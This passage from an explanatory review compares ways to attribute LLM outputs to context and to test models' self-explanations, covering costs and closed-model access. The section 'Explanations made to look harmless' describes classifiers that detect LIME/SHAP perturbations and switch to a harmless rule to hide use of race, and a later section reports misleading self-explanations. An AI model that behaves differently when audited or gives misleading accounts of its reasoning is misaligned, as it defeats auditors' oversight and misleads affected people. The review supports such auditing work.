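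Dividing the text differently can change the scores even without randomness. Suppose a sentence gives a date twice, once in each half. Removing both mentions lowers the response's log probability by 5, but removing only one doesn't change it. Leave-one-out gives the whole sentence a score of 5, but if the program splits the sentence in two, each half scores zero.

The scores also depend on the method. In the table above, removing the passage TokenShapley ranked highest erased 6% of the model's gain, compared with 75% for TracLLM, so the two methods must often have picked different passages. MExGen's rankings also depend on the scalarizer.

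Contributive scores should change when fine-tuning changes what the model knows, so a change in scores is not always a fault. Disagreement between scores is more worrying when the model, prompt and response are all the same. In that case, a user can trust a passage that several methods rank highly more than the exact order of the other passages.

### Where the influence came from, and how it worked

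In the Antarctica example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the model misread its source, but the score alone doesn't show this because the source sentence could have scored just as highly if the model had read it correctly.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* describes a clinician using a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. An attribution score might show that the blood pressure mattered, but not whether the prediction would change at 130 or only at 110, which the clinician and patient would want to know.

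Trinh and colleagues distinguish the effect of a passage's text on the response from the effect of the knowledge in the passage. Removal methods measure only the effect of the text, so their scores can't show which facts the model took from the passage or what it did with them.

Further experiments with the toolkits can answer only part of this objection. Changing the date in the museum article shows whether the answer follows the date, and SPEX can show that several sentences affect the answer only in combination. But these experiments cover only inputs and outputs. Describing the computation in between requires the mechanistic methods that ICX360 leaves out.

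### Explanations made to look harmless

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues, including one of LIME's inventors, showed that a dishonest developer could fool both LIME and SHAP. They built classifiers that used a sensitive attribute, such as race, to make decisions about real people, but switched to a harmless rule when they detected the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations then often highlighted an irrelevant feature instead of the sensitive one.

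This attack relies on perturbed inputs looking unnatural, so odd prompts are a security problem as well as a possible source of error. It targeted classifiers for tabular data. The result is now mainly of historical interest and doesn't show that any current language model behaves this way, but a provider could in principle train a model to respond differently when a prompt has sentences missing.

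Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend letting outside auditors run the model many times and combining the scores with other types of explanation. A model that recognises perturbations could still do so when an outside auditor sends them, though fluent edits or real cases would be harder to detect. An auditor who uses log probabilities also has to trust the provider to report them honestly.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

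A good explanation should help people predict what the model will do with a similar prompt, a property called counterfactual simulatability. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured it for news summaries and medical suggestions in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They studied GPT-4 Turbo's written explanations of its own outputs, not attribution scores.

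For example, the model might explain that a summary should include the key event. The researchers then had it summarise another article that contained a key event, and annotators checked whether the new summary mentioned it. For news, 81% to 89% of the items in the explanations appeared in the new summaries, depending on how the researchers asked for the explanation. For medical suggestions, the figure was 51% to 59%. The researchers suggest that explanations work better for skills such as summarising than for tasks that depend on the model's knowledge.

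The high figure for news is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because the researchers told the model to keep its explanations of summaries general, and most readers would expect a news summary to include the key event anyway. The study didn't compare these participants with people who hadn't seen the explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) did include such a comparison. Its 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction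 because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

Explanations helped language models more than they helped people. When Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two models, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The models' predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, so the models are poor substitutes for people in such tests.

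This matters for interpreting Mayne and colleagues' more positive results, because they used five language models to make the predictions. They tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

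NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and the two $A$ terms are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanations provide 30% of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. These explanations carried information about the models' behaviour, but people may learn less from them than the predictors did.

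There is even less evidence about attribution scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' survey tested only what people found convincing, and Urban's experiment used a language model instead of people. A better test would show people the highlighted text and ask them to predict how the response would change if someone edited that text.

### Asking the model to explain itself

Asking the model for an explanation takes a single request and can produce something a score can't, such as a general rule. A researcher can test the model's self-knowledge by asking it what change to its input would lead it to give a different answer, then running it on the edited input to see whether the answer changes.

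*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) did this with seven open models. Llama-3.3-70B gave the target answer 94% of the time after editing film reviews, but only 13% of the time after editing school maths problems. In one example, a model had to change a problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would become 25. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

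The maths results reflect arithmetic skill as much as self-knowledge, because writing a problem with a given answer can be harder than solving one. Current models are much better at mathematics, so they would probably score higher even if they knew no more about their own reasoning.

The study also shows why such tests need a fresh conversation. On the maths problems, Mistral Small never reached its target answer when it was given only the new problem, but it reached it 86% of the time when the earlier request was still in the prompt.

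Stronger models struggle instead to find an edit just large enough to change their predictions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3, on simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. When free to make any edit, o3 always changed its prediction, but often with an extreme edit. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, o3's success rate fell to about 40%, mostly because its edits were too small. CELL avoids this problem by checking each edit it tries.

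The evidence on whether larger models explain themselves better is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The share of edits that changed the model's own prediction rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

In the main test by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model in each family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, although they write that smaller models tended to do better. Mayne and colleagues saw a clear benefit from size in one family of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones. They suggest that size matters little once a model reaches a modest level of ability.

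Changing how a model is asked for an explanation can make the explanation look better without making it more accurate. Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to name the important words before editing them. The edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked, but they changed the model's prediction less often.

Self-explanations may still contain information that no other source can provide. Mayne and colleagues compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. This is the best evidence that models have some access to their own reasons, in contrast to the poor results on minimal edits in another paper led by Mayne.

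Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. This suggests a hidden preference, but Mayne and colleagues found little sign of a general attempt to hide social bias. In the income task, misleading explanations were linked to changes in education or occupation, but not to changes in sex, race or age.

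Attribution methods have the clear advantage of testing the model instead of relying on its own account. C-LIME also beat the models' own rankings in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' comparison, although the test favoured C-LIME. Leave-one-out can also check a model's claim that it relied on a particular sentence, using one extra run.

### Cost and access to closed models

The table compares the cost of explaining one response to a prompt with 98 sentences of context, as in ContextCite's Antarctica example.

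| Method | Runs of the model | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 98 | Log probabilities, or text with a scalarizer |
| ContextCite | 32 | Log probabilities |
| C-LIME | 490 to 980, before it splits any sentences | Log probabilities, or text with a scalarizer |
| Gradient norm | One forward and one backward | The model's internals |
| Self-explanation | One new response | Text |

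ContextCite's advantage over leave-one-out is larger than the number of runs suggests, because each of its ablations keeps about 49 sentences on average, while each leave-one-out ablation keeps 97. In total, ContextCite processes about a sixth as much context. C-LIME needs the most runs because it uses 5 or 10 for each sentence.

The gradient method takes the least computation to produce scores, although a backward pass usually takes about twice as much as a forward one. Integrated Gradients takes more because it repeats the calculation at many points along its path.

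These figures are for runs in which the model only has to score an existing response. With text-only access, the same number of runs takes longer and usually costs more.

Text-only methods work with any closed model that accepts prompts. They include CELL, SHAP's text-only mode, and both MExGen and leave-one-out when used with a text scalarizer. ContextCite and Captum's perturbation methods need the log probability of a user-supplied response. A service that reports probabilities only for the tokens it has just written isn't enough, because the model may write something different when a sentence is removed from the prompt.

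Open weights don't guarantee access to log probabilities when the model runs on someone else's server. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used Llama-3 through an IBM service that returned only text, and they couldn't reliably get log probabilities from DeepSeek-V3 at the time. Providers can change what they return, so users should check the current documentation for their model and service.

Gradient and attention methods, including Token Highlighter and MIRAGE, don't work with closed models. The closest substitute is to run them on an open model, as AttnTrace did to trace GPT-5's answers.
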